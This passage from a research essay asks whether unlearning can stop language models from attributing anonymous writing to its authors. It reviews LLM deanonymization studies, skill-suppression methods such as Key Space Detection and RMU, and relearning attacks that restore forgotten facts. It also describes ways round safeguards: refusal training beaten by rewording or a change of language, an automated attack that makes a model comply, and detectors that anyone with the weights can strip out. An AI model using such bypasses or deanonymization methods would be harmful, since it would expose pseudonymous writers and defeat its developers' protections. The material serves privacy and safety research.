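| Right author chosen first, from start to finish | 0% | 7.8% |
| One suspect (F1) | 0.645 | 0.827 |
| Three suspects (F1) | 0.291 | 0.595 |

Without the database, the agent almost never got as far as comparing the right author's writing. With it, the search usually put the right author on the list of candidates, but SALA ranked them first in only 12.5% of those cases.

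The rows with suspects show that having many samples helps. The searches without the database used at most ten articles per suspect, while the database held up to 500. With ten articles from the database, the F1 score with a single suspect was 0.674, and it improved little beyond about 300 articles. By the usual definition of F1, a system that attributed every article to the suspect would score 0.667, so the results with ten articles aren't clearly better. Several of the measurements are also totals, such as the number of different words, so they partly reflect how long a journalist's articles tend to be.

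Rewriting the article worked well as a defence. When a model changed the features that had revealed the author, the score for one suspect fell from 0.827 to 0.561, and the share of searches with the right author in the top three fell from 15.6% to 1.2%. An author can do this without any company's cooperation, though it is less reasonable to ask this of a novelist.

### Linking accounts through what people write about

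An agent does much better when it has years of someone's posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts as a profile and removed names, usernames and web addresses. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Its precision was 90% (226 of 251).

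For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues replaced open web search with a fixed set of candidates. A model extracts identifying details from each account, an embedding search produces a shortlist, and further models choose the likeliest match and estimate their confidence in it. The system gives no answer when its confidence is low. The main test used 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, the system's recall was 45.1%, compared with 4.4% for the embedding search alone and 0.1% for an older statistical method. Recall was 33.0% at the same size and precision in a related experiment that varied the number of candidates, so the 45.1% figure may depend on the settings.

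| Task | Candidates | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users to real names | Open web | 90% | 67% |
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 99% | 45.1% |
| Older to newer comments by Reddit users | 10,000 | 99% | About 33% |
| Users across film forums on Reddit | 9,781 | 99% | 2.8% |

These results depend mainly on content. The system mostly compares summaries, and a summary of someone's job, city and hobbies loses most of their small habits of wording. Lermen and colleagues point out that authorship research usually tries to control for topic, whereas their method uses it. The film test is the extreme case, because each profile contained only opinions about films. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% for those with ten or more films in common.

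The study is therefore weak evidence about an unsigned short story, which may reveal almost nothing about the writer's life. It is much stronger evidence about Kesby's hypothetical forum account, where over several years she might mention Grimsby, her publisher and a bad knee. Making a model forget her biography wouldn't help in that case, because the model can get the same facts from the account and the public web.

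Lermen and colleagues list several limits of their own. People who link their accounts publicly may be careless about anonymity in other ways, so they are probably easier to identify than most. In the main tests, every person also had a match among the candidates, which an attacker couldn't assume. Let π be the share of people who really have a match. The paper gives

precision = π·TPR ÷ (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR),

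where TPR is recall, FMR is how often the system picks the wrong match for someone who has one, and FPIR is how often it picks a match for someone who has none. With made-up values of 0.45, 0.005 and 0.005, precision is 99% when everyone has a match. When only one person in a hundred has one, it drops to 47%. The attacker can restore it by demanding more confidence, at the cost of recall. In the Reddit test that split users' comments by date, recall at 90% precision levelled off at around 9% as matches became very rare.

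In one test, the agent tried to identify people who were really anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details, and the agent tried to identify the 33 who discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of its identifications correct and two wrong, but they had to check them by hand and can't be certain.

The most important limitation for unlearning is that the models may have recognised some of the accounts from memory, because they had probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit. Lermen and colleagues reply that more reasoning improved the results, which memory alone wouldn't explain. That is only partly convincing, because Desai and colleagues found that more reasoning also helps a model name people it knows slightly. Lermen and colleagues add that the threat to privacy is real whether or not the models had memorised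 anything. That is a fair warning to forum users, but unlearning could remove only the part of the threat that comes from memory. Repeating the study with accounts opened after the models' training ended would show how much of the threat that is.

### Inference as a privacy harm

According to Lermen and colleagues, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that language models can infer someone's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. The paper challenged the view, implicit in unlearning, that privacy is a matter of what a model has stored. A model that works out from Kesby's posts that she lives near the Humber is using knowledge of north-east England, which no forget set about Kesby would contain.

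Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, extend the point into a list of five kinds of incident:

- A model repeats personal data from its training.
- A provider exposes users' conversations, through a breach or a policy that they never really agreed to.
- An agent leaks information from its prompt or from documents it has access to.
- A model infers personal attributes from text that doesn't state them.
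- A model with search gathers scattered public facts about one person.

In one example, a research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites often ask for such details in security questions. The model may never have memorised the cat's name, in which case there would be nothing to unlearn.

Unlearning acts directly only on the first kind of incident, but attribution can involve several kinds. Naming Kesby from memory uses a link the model learned in training. Matching her story to chapters in the prompt takes inference, and finding her through her forum posts takes both inference and search.

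Mireshghallah and Li also reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92% dealt with either memorised training data or cryptographic protection for conversations, and the other three kinds of incident together accounted for less than 8%. The count shows what researchers study but not which problem does more harm, so their claim that the most pressing harms lie outside memorisation is a judgement, supported by case studies. It is persuasive for pseudonymous accounts with long histories, but less so for a single unsigned review, where the best models' success depends heavily on their familiarity with the writer.

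### Does forgetting raise the cost?

Forgetting could still be useful because it removes the easiest method, in which the model names the author from memory after a single prompt. Without this method, someone has to find candidates, collect their writing and compare it, and a person who is only curious about an anonymous post may not bother. The benefit should be greatest for authors whose texts are hard to find.

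The results from Zhang and Zhang support this. Without a prepared database, their agent identified nobody from a single article, and it performed poorly with known suspects. The film test also supports this, since people who had left little to compare were rarely identified.

The cost can also be very low. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 to run their web agent on each profile. Over 338 profiles with 226 successes, that comes to roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name, excluding the researchers' time. If the chatbot has web search built in, the user may hardly notice the difference between asking it to remember and asking it to look. A database costs more, but its owner can use it repeatedly. If it costs F to build and each search costs c, then n searches cost

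F ÷ n + c

each. A jealous colleague who wants to identify one person pays the whole of F, while a company that wants to identify thousands pays almost none of it per person. Forgetting is therefore a better obstacle to the colleague, unless the colleague already has a suspect and a few emails to compare.

The reply also assumes that the model could name the author before it forgot them.

| | Texts easy to find | Texts hard to find |
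|---|---|---|
| Model could name the author from memory | Removes a shortcut, but matching and search still work | May raise the cost considerably |
| Model could not name the author | Changes little | Changes little |

Most people whose texts are hard to find are probably in the bottom row, since models rarely name writers who have published little. The top right contains a smaller group whose writing was in the training data but has since become hard to find, such as a blogger who deleted ten years of signed posts after an AI company had copied them, or regular members of a forum that has closed. The model's weights may be one of the few remaining records linking these people's prose to their names, although web archives may also hold copies.

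Kesby belongs in the top left. If a model without web search forgot her, a reader with no suspect could not get her name by asking it one question. But her novels are on sale, so anyone who already suspects her can buy one and paste a chapter into the prompt.

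## Can the general skill of attribution be removed without harming the model?

To stop a model from matching Kesby's story to chapters in the prompt, a developer would have to remove its ability to compare anyone's writing. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to do this. Researchers have blocked other skills, such as Python programming, and have suppressed a whole domain of hazardous knowledge, with little measured damage elsewhere. Attribution looks harder to remove because the same ability helps a model predict ordinary text. A developer can probably get a model to refuse most requests to name an author, but removing the skill would probably make the model worse at any task that depends on how someone writes.

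### A skill that nearly all text teaches

A model that has picked up Kesby's use of "whilst" from the first half of one of her novels will predict the second half slightly better than a model that hasn't. Most documents in the training data have a single author, so most of them give the model practice at picking up a writer's habits. This practice doesn't depend on names, so a model retrained with every byline deleted would presumably still learn to tell when two passages share an author, though it would form few links between styles and names.

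Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a definition that shows why this matters. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour that the examples illustrate. Let S_full be every training example of the behaviour. The developer supplies only some of them, and the method has to generalise to the rest, so that the result has the same distribution as

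Train(D ∖ S_full).

For Python, S_full would be roughly all the Python code in the training data, which a developer could at least try to find. For attribution, S_full would be nearly all of D, so the reference model would have been trained on almost nothing. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition. They give the example of edge detection, which may arise from many different training examples and may not have a natural subset to remove.

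A small forget set wouldn't help much. If a model would do just as well without certain examples, even untraining them perfectly changes almost nothing. That could easily be true of a few thousand pairs of texts marked "same author". Triantafillou and colleagues also cite an experiment on corrupted training data in which untraining methods failed badly when the forget set held only part of the corruption. Any list of attribution examples would be similarly incomplete.

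A developer could instead define the skill by a test and change the model until the model fails that test. Yoon and colleagues call this capability suppression and point out that somebody has to choose the boundary. For example, forgetting how to make bombs might or might not include forgetting the relevant chemistry. With attribution, the developer would have to decide whether the model may say that a passage reads like Hemingway, or point out that one paragraph of a student's essay sounds different from the others.

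### Refusal and removal

The easiest option is to train the model to reply that it doesn't identify authors. This leaves the skill in the weights, so the model can still use it when answering other requests. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe refusal training as the main safeguard against harmful requests and cite several kinds of attack that get past it. Sometimes rewording the question is enough, and Yoon and colleagues add that asking in another language can also work.

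The skill would have to stay removed however the user phrased the request. Some methods fall between refusal and removal. They change a model's activations, the temporary values it computes from a text, but not its weights.

### Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, propose two methods that need no training. Both work on a model's feed-forward layers, in which thousands of units called neurons respond to the text so far. In its simplest form, a layer computes

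output = W_down σ(W_up z),

where z is the layer's input. W_up z gives each neuron a raw value, the function σ turns the raw values into activations, and W_down combines the activations into the layer's output.

Neuron Adjust treats each neuron separately. To make a model forget Python but keep school mathematics, it goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on a set of Python problems and a set of mathematics problems, and record every neuron's raw values. Summarise them as two bell curves, with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f for Python, and μ_r and σ_r for mathematics.
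2. Choose the neurons whose two means differ most. The main tests used between 0.5% and 3% of all neurons.
3. When someone uses the model, compare each chosen neuron's value v with the two curves. If v is at least as likely under the mathematics curve, leave it alone.
4. Otherwise, usually replace v with μ_r − σ_r(v − μ_f) ÷ σ_f. The probability of doing so is p_f ÷ (p_f + p_r), where p_f and p_r are the likelihoods of v under the two curves.

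Suppose a neuron averages 4 on Python, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 4.5 is half a standard deviation above the Python mean. The matching value for mathematics is 1.25, which the formula reflects about the mathematics mean to give 0.75. The reflection moves the neuron a little further from its usual values on Python.

Key Space Detection treats the activations of all the neurons in a layer as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The method runs the model on problems that use the skill to be forgotten, records the point at the end of each problem, and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ in every dimension. It then defines a box with the range μ ± ασ in each dimension. If the model's activations fall inside the box during use, the system stops the answer and prints "Your query is not valid."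 In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with α = 15 contained nearly all the school mathematics problems, and no Python problems fell inside until α passed 20.

On most tasks, Key Space Detection lowered performance on the target skill by over 80% of its original level, and on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. The table shows the results when Li, Sun and Weng blocked two skills at once in Llama-3-70B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

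| Test | Original (% right) | With Key Space Detection (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 47.5 | 8.1 |
| Python (MBPP) | 61.1 | 0.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9 | 64.8 |

Neuron Adjust was less precise, especially with related skills. Li, Sun and Weng also tried to make a model forget one of seven languages at a time. Neuron Adjust did well with English, Spanish and Hindi, but when they targeted German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, the model also got significantly worse in at least one other language. Selective Pruning, an earlier method that deletes neurons, did worse still. When it deleted 0.01% of neurons to remove coding skill, the model produced nonsense, probably because coding and mathematics share neurons.

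Neither of the new methods removes anything from the weights. Key Space Detection uses a detector inside the model to trigger a refusal, and anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the detector. The method may also block only questions that look like GSM8K or MBPP problems, leaving the model able to do mathematics in other formats. MMLU includes several subjects in mathematics and computing, and the score should have fallen by more than 0.1 points if the method had blocked those questions too.

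That would be a serious weakness for attribution, because school mathematics problems resemble one another while an attribution prompt can contain any prose. A box drawn around prompts that ask "Who wrote this?" might miss a user who asks which of five folders a stray chapter belongs in, and one large enough to cover every comparison of two passages would also block people who want help with editing. Neuron Adjust needs examples of what the model should keep. For attribution, these would be other tasks that involve prose, which probably use many of the same neurons, so the trouble with German and Arabic could recur. Li, Sun and Weng say that their methods can remove only what a dataset captures, and that forgetting one skill while keeping another that depends on it needs a finer analysis.

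### Hazardous knowledge

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes a model's weights, unlike either of those methods. Li, Pan and colleagues developed it alongside WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that cost over $200,000 to write. The questions cover knowledge close to what someone would need for a biological, chemical or cyber attack, but leave out the most sensitive material.

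RMU minimises L_forget + αL_retain, where

L_forget = average of ‖M_new(x) − t‖² over hazardous texts,

L_retain = average of ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖² over ordinary texts.

M_old(x) and M_new(x) are the activations at one layer before and after the change, and α now sets the balance between the two terms. The target t is a random direction, fixed in advance and scaled up, so hazardous text produces activations that the later layers can't use. Instead of a random direction, an earlier version called CUT took the activations for "You are a novice at" a topic such as bioterrorism, subtracted those for "You are an expert at" the same topic, and pushed the model in the resulting direction.

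For hazardous texts, the researchers used the biology papers behind the benchmark's questions and passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Wikipedia articles served as the ordinary texts. The method never trained on the questions themselves. These are the results, where guessing would score 25%:

| Model | Hazardous biology (%) | Hazardous cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
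| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three other methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr. SCRUB, the best of the three on biology, lowered that score only to 43.8%, and it cut Zephyr's conversation rating from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU lowered the rating only to 7.10.

Li, Pan and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to pick out the right answers, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They then used an automated attack that searches for text to make a model comply. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500, though they tried just one prompt per subject. They still concede that RMU may obfuscate knowledge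 more than it removes it, because it changes only three layers. These tests also don't show whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

RMU lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly, but accuracy dropped greatly on virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the ones it targeted. Accuracy on college biology and college computer science was preserved. Li, Pan and colleagues didn't apply RMU to chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

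Later work has mostly tried to reduce this kind of damage. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU-style methods for disturbing activations regardless of which features they carry. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the damage to the vocabulary, sentence patterns and reasoning that hazardous and harmless tasks share. Its method maps the model's activations on harmless questions from the same field to isolate what the model should keep. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) objects that nobody can interpret RMU's changes to the weights. It instead uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that are easier to understand, and holds chosen features at set values.

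Researchers call knowledge "entangled" when it shares much of its structure in the network with other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varies entanglement by changing how a model is trained, while keeping the data and the unlearning algorithm fixed. It finds that more entanglement leads to more collateral damage, although the change in training may have altered other properties of the model too. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that a fact's connections to the rest of a model's knowledge help predict whether it will come back after unlearning. The predictions scored up to 0.834 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

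Attribution is probably about as entangled as a skill can be, but RMU has a more basic problem, which is what to use as the hazardous text. Papers on stylometry would be the closest counterpart to the biology papers. A model trained to forget those might no longer know about Mosteller and Wallace, but it could probably still compare two stories, since it didn't learn to do that from papers. If the developer used prompts that ask for an author, RMU might well produce another detector of such prompts. Using prose in general would scramble the model's response to nearly everything.

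The retain set is a problem as well. Li, Pan and colleagues prepared harmless texts on biology and computing, but found that RMU worked better when the ordinary texts were very different from the hazardous ones, so they chose Wikipedia. All prose has a style, so a developer who wanted to remove attribution would have nothing equally different to retain. CUT might avoid part of this problem, since "You are a novice at identifying authors" is easy to write, but it would still need texts on which to apply the change. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that representation misdirection can have side effects on a model's other behaviour, and cautions that its experiments don't establish that developers can reliably control arbitrary capabilities this way.

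WMDP is also an easier case than attribution because it mainly tests knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues note that a model with a high score might still lack the reasoning to use that knowledge. Success on WMDP is good evidence that a developer can suppress a field of knowledge with some damage to related fields, but much weaker evidence that a developer can suppress an ability the model uses in every field.

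### The argument from prediction

A stronger reason to expect harm is that attribution can be done through text prediction, which is what language models do. If a model predicts a text better after reading another sample by the same author, anyone who can see the model's probabilities can use them to compare authors.

Let x be Kesby's unsigned story, and let s_K and s_T be samples by Kesby and by her rival Ann Tolliver. A user runs the model twice, once with each sample in the prompt, and calculates

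G = log P(x | s_K) − log P(x | s_T).

With natural logarithms, G is in units called nats, and a gap of one nat means that the story is about 2.7 times as probable after one sample as after the other. Suppose Kesby's sample helps by only 0.05 nats per token. Over 200 tokens, or about 150 words, the gap is

200 × 0.05 = 10 nats,

and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated and the two writers were equally likely to begin with, the odds are 22,000 to 1 that Kesby wrote the story. With 20 tokens the same advantage gives one nat, and odds of less than 3 to 1, which helps to explain why short texts are so hard to attribute.

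Real models aren't perfectly calibrated, and a gap can come from subject matter. If Kesby's sample and the unsigned story are both set in a harbour, the sample makes words like "trawler" more likely whoever wrote the story. Odds of 22,000 to 1 would then be far too high.

The method of Miralles-González and colleagues reduces this problem. A model first rewrites both texts in a neutral style. The prompt then shows the neutral and original versions of the sample, followed by the neutral version of the unsigned text. The score is the probability that the model gives to the unsigned text's original wording. The neutral version already supplies most of the content, so a good sample mainly helps with style. In a test on fan fiction, the method chose the right author for 72% of texts with a Llama model of one billion weights and 89% with one of eight billion, compared with 76% for the best model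 built specially for authorship. Larger models also did better on the two other fiction tests, but not on a messy collection of company emails, where every version stayed below 25%. The researchers add that it may not be possible to separate style from content completely.

In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) show more cleanly that predicting an author's text can be enough to identify who wrote it. They trained a separate small GPT-2 model from scratch for each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, using 643,041 tokens by that novelist and nothing by anyone else. They then tested every model on a held-out book by each novelist. The model trained on the same author predicted the book best in all ten repetitions, which used different random choices, so picking the model with the lowest error identified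 all eight authors correctly.

They also applied the method to the fifteenth *Oz* book, which the publisher credited to L. Frank Baum but most scholars now attribute to Ruth Plumly Thompson. The Thompson model predicted it better than the Baum model did. Each model also did better on its own author's book set outside Oz, so a shared setting does not fully explain the results.

To find out what the models had learned, Stropkay and colleagues replaced some of the words in the text with a placeholder and trained new models on it. The new models reliably learned six of the eight authors' patterns from content words alone, five from small words like "the" and "of", and three from parts of speech. Models trained on the original text did better than any of these. The models seem to combine many kinds of clues, so a developer couldn't remove the skill by hiding one of them.

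This experiment involved training a separate model for each author and averaging over a whole book, so it doesn't show that an ordinary model can do the same with 200 tokens and a sample in the prompt. Prediction also isn't always the best way to compare authors. *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-2's predictions beat the best earlier results on a set of blogs but did worse than simple counts of short word or character sequences on another dataset.

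Complete removal would require the gap G to be close to zero for every pair of writers, so the model would have to predict Kesby's story equally well after her own chapters and after Tolliver's. A developer could train for this. The average harm would look small, since losing 0.05 nats per token lowers the typical probability of the right token by only about 5%. But it would affect text where someone's style matters. If Kesby pasted in half a chapter and asked for the next page, the model would be no more likely to write "whilst" than if Tolliver had asked.

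A developer might accept that harm. The skill could also be removed only partly, because answering a question about authorship and predicting text are different tasks. A developer could make a model's answers about authorship useless while its probabilities could still be used to identify the right author. Those probabilities already work better than direct questions for verifying authorship. Anyone with the weights could read them, as could customers of any service that reports them.

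### Is it enough to block the name?

Most people use a chatbot through a company's website, where they see its answers but never its probabilities. If the model won't name an author, the skill behind the naming may not matter much to them, so blocking that last step might protect Kesby with almost no downside. How well this works depends on what answer the user needs.

| Task | What the user needs | Effect of blocking names |
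|---|---|---|
| Naming from memory | A name | Stops direct requests, though a description may still give the author away |
| Matching | A label, such as "sample C" | None |
| Verification | "Yes" or "no" | None |

The objection is strong when the model is asked to name an author. A person with no suspect needs the name, so a refusal would stop many casual attempts. The model could still reveal the author's identity indirectly, for example by describing the author as a crime novelist from Grimsby. The company would also have to decide how to handle harmless requests, such as one from a reader who has found a few lines of an old poem and wants to know who wrote them.

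Blocking names doesn't prevent matching, where the user can label the samples with letters, or verification, where the answer is one word. A company could make its model refuse to compare the authorship of any texts, but the user could still ask which chapter would go best with a story in a collection, or how similar the sentence rhythms are. Such questions would presumably give less accurate results, but they look just like ordinary literary criticism.

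### Other uses of the same skill

Protecting an author's identity can depend on attribution. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had language models profile a writer's style from a few samples, then rewrite the writer's text to remove the features that stood out. On blogs and reviews, this lowered the F1 scores of attribution models by 60–70% while keeping the text readable. Zhang and Zhang's rewriting defence also relied on attribution, because it used the agent's explanation of how it had identified an author as the instructions for the rewrite. A model that couldn't tell what was distinctive about Kesby's prose would be of little use for disguising it.

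Ordinary editing also needs some of the skill. A model must be able to notice differences in style to make a new paragraph match the rest of a report or to keep two characters' voices distinct.

Miralles-González and colleagues list several uses for attribution besides the disputed *Oz* book, including anonymous literary works, texts written under a false name, plagiarism detection and the search for coordinated disinformation campaigns. A teacher who suspects that a student didn't write an essay needs verification, the same task as checking whether Kesby wrote an anonymous post. In forensic work, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a method based on Llama3-70B that, given one sample, picked the right author from ten about 85% of the time on film reviews and blogs.

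Some of these uses are hard to separate from the harm. Miralles-González and colleagues include linking people's identities across online platforms among the forensic applications. The same method that can help an investigator find someone who makes threats can help a stalker find a pseudonymous blogger.

Specialists may lose less than it seems if the skill is removed. A literary scholar doesn't need a chatbot to attribute texts, since Stropkay and colleagues managed with small models they trained themselves, and word counts still work well in some cases. Snoopers can use those tools too, but fewer of them will take the trouble. For hazardous knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the public gets the unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, get the original. A company could do the same with attribution and give the full model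 to forensic linguists and historians. But a novelist who wants help keeping a chapter in her own voice is an ordinary member of the public, so she would get the unlearned model, which can't recognize her voice.

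## What do relearning attacks show about forgotten facts and about a removed skill?

If a model stops naming Kesby after unlearning, the link between her prose and her name may be gone, or the weights may still hold it. Researchers can check with a relearning attack, which trains the unlearned model a little further to see what comes back. The results for facts are fairly clear, since brief training restores most of the facts a model learned in its original training. The usual methods therefore mainly suppress facts. The same test should work for a link between an author's style and name. It works much less well for the skill of identifying authors. A model can learn to compare authors from almost anyone's writing, so further training would improve the skill even if unlearning had removed it completely.

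### Held-out facts

The training data in a relearning attack has to leave out the facts being tested and give no way to guess them. If the model can then answer, its weights must have held those facts already. A tester who instead trains the model on a page about Kesby's childhood in Grimsby, then asks where she grew up, finds out only that the model can still learn new facts.

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly before unlearning and 30% after it. The tester trains it on some of the forgotten facts, and its accuracy on the others rises to 80%. The share of the lost accuracy that came back is

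(80 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) = 83%.

The tester also needs a control model that never knew any of these facts. If the control gets the same training and stays at 30%, the training did not teach the held-out facts, and the unlearned model's extra 50 points came from information already in its weights. If the control rises to 70%, most of the recovery could be new learning. Yoon and colleagues also recommend comparing any recovery with that of a model retrained without the forget set.

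Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights of a model trained on it, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the answer if

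I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would be no different, apart from the usual randomness of training.

The definition extends to the link between a writing style and a name. That link is gone if the unlearned weights would have come out the same had Kesby's publisher printed another name on all four novels.

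Nobody can measure this quantity directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger split the forgotten facts at random into two sets, T and V. They train the unlearned model on T and test it on V. The developer applied unlearning to both sets together, so training that undoes the suppression of T will often undo it for V too.

### What came back in 2024

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, ran an early test of this kind on TOFU. They used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten of the invented authors. For each author they chose one book, set aside every question-answer pair that mentioned it, and trained the unlearned model on some of the remaining pairs. Before unlearning, the model could name *Le Petit Sultan* as one of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's books. After unlearning, it answered "Tensor Law" instead. After further training on text that mentioned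 only another of his books, it gave *Le Petit Sultan* again.

When the unlearning was light, relearning recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning made them harder to recover. Success fell for every version of the model after about 40 relearning steps.

Hu and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to authorship because it concerns prose. They made a Llama model memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it. Next, they trained it on general facts about three of the characters, written by GPT-4 and containing none of the excerpt. Given the first half of an 80-word passage, the model now reproduced much more of the second half than it had just after unlearning, some of it word for word. So if a developer made a model forget Kesby's novels, training it on interviews and reviews might bring back some of her prose. It might bring back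 her style-name link too, though the experiment tested only whether the model could recite a passage, and recognising who wrote a new one is a different skill.

Hu and colleagues also tested which associations return most easily. In their test, pairs of names that had appeared together more often were easier to restore. They trained a model on lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", made it forget the lists, and then trained it on text that ended at "Anthony". In the longest of three relearning runs, "Mark" came back in 100% of tests if the pair had appeared seven times, 23% if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. If style behaves in the same way, the link between a prolific author's style and name would be the easiest to restore, as well as the hardest to suppress.

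The relearning text didn't have to contain "Anthony". Training on lists of women's names restored the pair in 20% of tests, and training on gibberish restored it in 9%, compared with 0% without training.

Deeb and Roger used larger sets of facts and a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Three of their four datasets cover facts the model learned in its original training: the years of major events, general knowledge from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In each run they trained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. They applied unlearning to facts written as prose but tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed by blocking one format.

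The recovery rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU, and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. Applying RMU more heavily didn't prevent recovery of the years of events, even when this lowered accuracy to 25% on material the model was meant to keep.

Their fourth dataset consists of invented people's birth years, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was high for RMU here too, but below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. In the worked example above, the rate would be 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, but even the control's would be 30 ÷ 90, or 33%. A model that had never seen the invented birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after training on T. So if the original model was right nearly every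 time, a rate below 35% means that the attack recovered almost nothing.

Another experiment suggests that the attack can expose facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, so the first half must still have held the facts. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers may therefore really have removed most of the facts in the main test.

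This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' recovery of the TOFU titles, which the model had also learned through fine-tuning. The difference may be that Al-Kuwaiti's books share an author, while strangers' birth years are unrelated to one another. Recovery in the TOFU test also worked best where the unlearning was light. Kesby's novels are more like Al-Kuwaiti's books, because the same name and habits appear in all of them.

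### Newer methods

Methods that score better on TOFU can still be vulnerable to relearning. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on TOFU's smallest forget set, as judged by a language model, while the next best method scored 0.83. But the performance of BLADE's method suffered after one round of training on the forget set. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares three relearning attacks on TOFU, which train on retained data, forgotten data, or both. Training on both recovered the most for every method. A model could seem robust to training on retained data alone, yet return most of the forgotten answers once the attack included forgotten data.

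Attacks that train on the forget set are hard to interpret because the training data contains the test answers. They show how easily someone who has the material can put it back into the model. To find out whether the weights still held the material, the tester needs to give the same training to a model that never learned it and compare the results. *Distance Is Not Enough* provides such a model for each forget set.

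A model can also regain little accuracy in a relearning attack because unlearning damaged it or barely changed it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes attacks on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B after attempts to unlearn WMDP's hazardous knowledge. The version that used RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained little only because unlearning had wrecked their general behaviour, and versions that unlearning had barely changed had nothing to regain.

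### Why forgetting is fragile

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the forget set vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components, and a relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes to minor components were much more likely to last.

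The dominant components carry what many texts have in common, so training on almost any similar text pushes them back towards their old values. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that the attack reverses:

recoveryₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is the variance along component k, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. Suppose that cT is 1. A dominant component with a variance of 3 recovers 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, of its old value, while a minor one with a variance of 0.03 recovers only 3%. The attacker would need 100 times as many steps to restore the minor component equally well. The derivation treats the model as roughly linear, so it is more reliable for short attacks than for long ones.

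Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating how much the model still has to forget, which pushes the changes into the minor components. It can be added to other methods, including RMU and MLP Breaking, which drives the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original directions. A related technique, CIR, removes dominant components from the weight updates. The table shows accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions, using Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts.

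| Method | After unlearning (%) | After relearning (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
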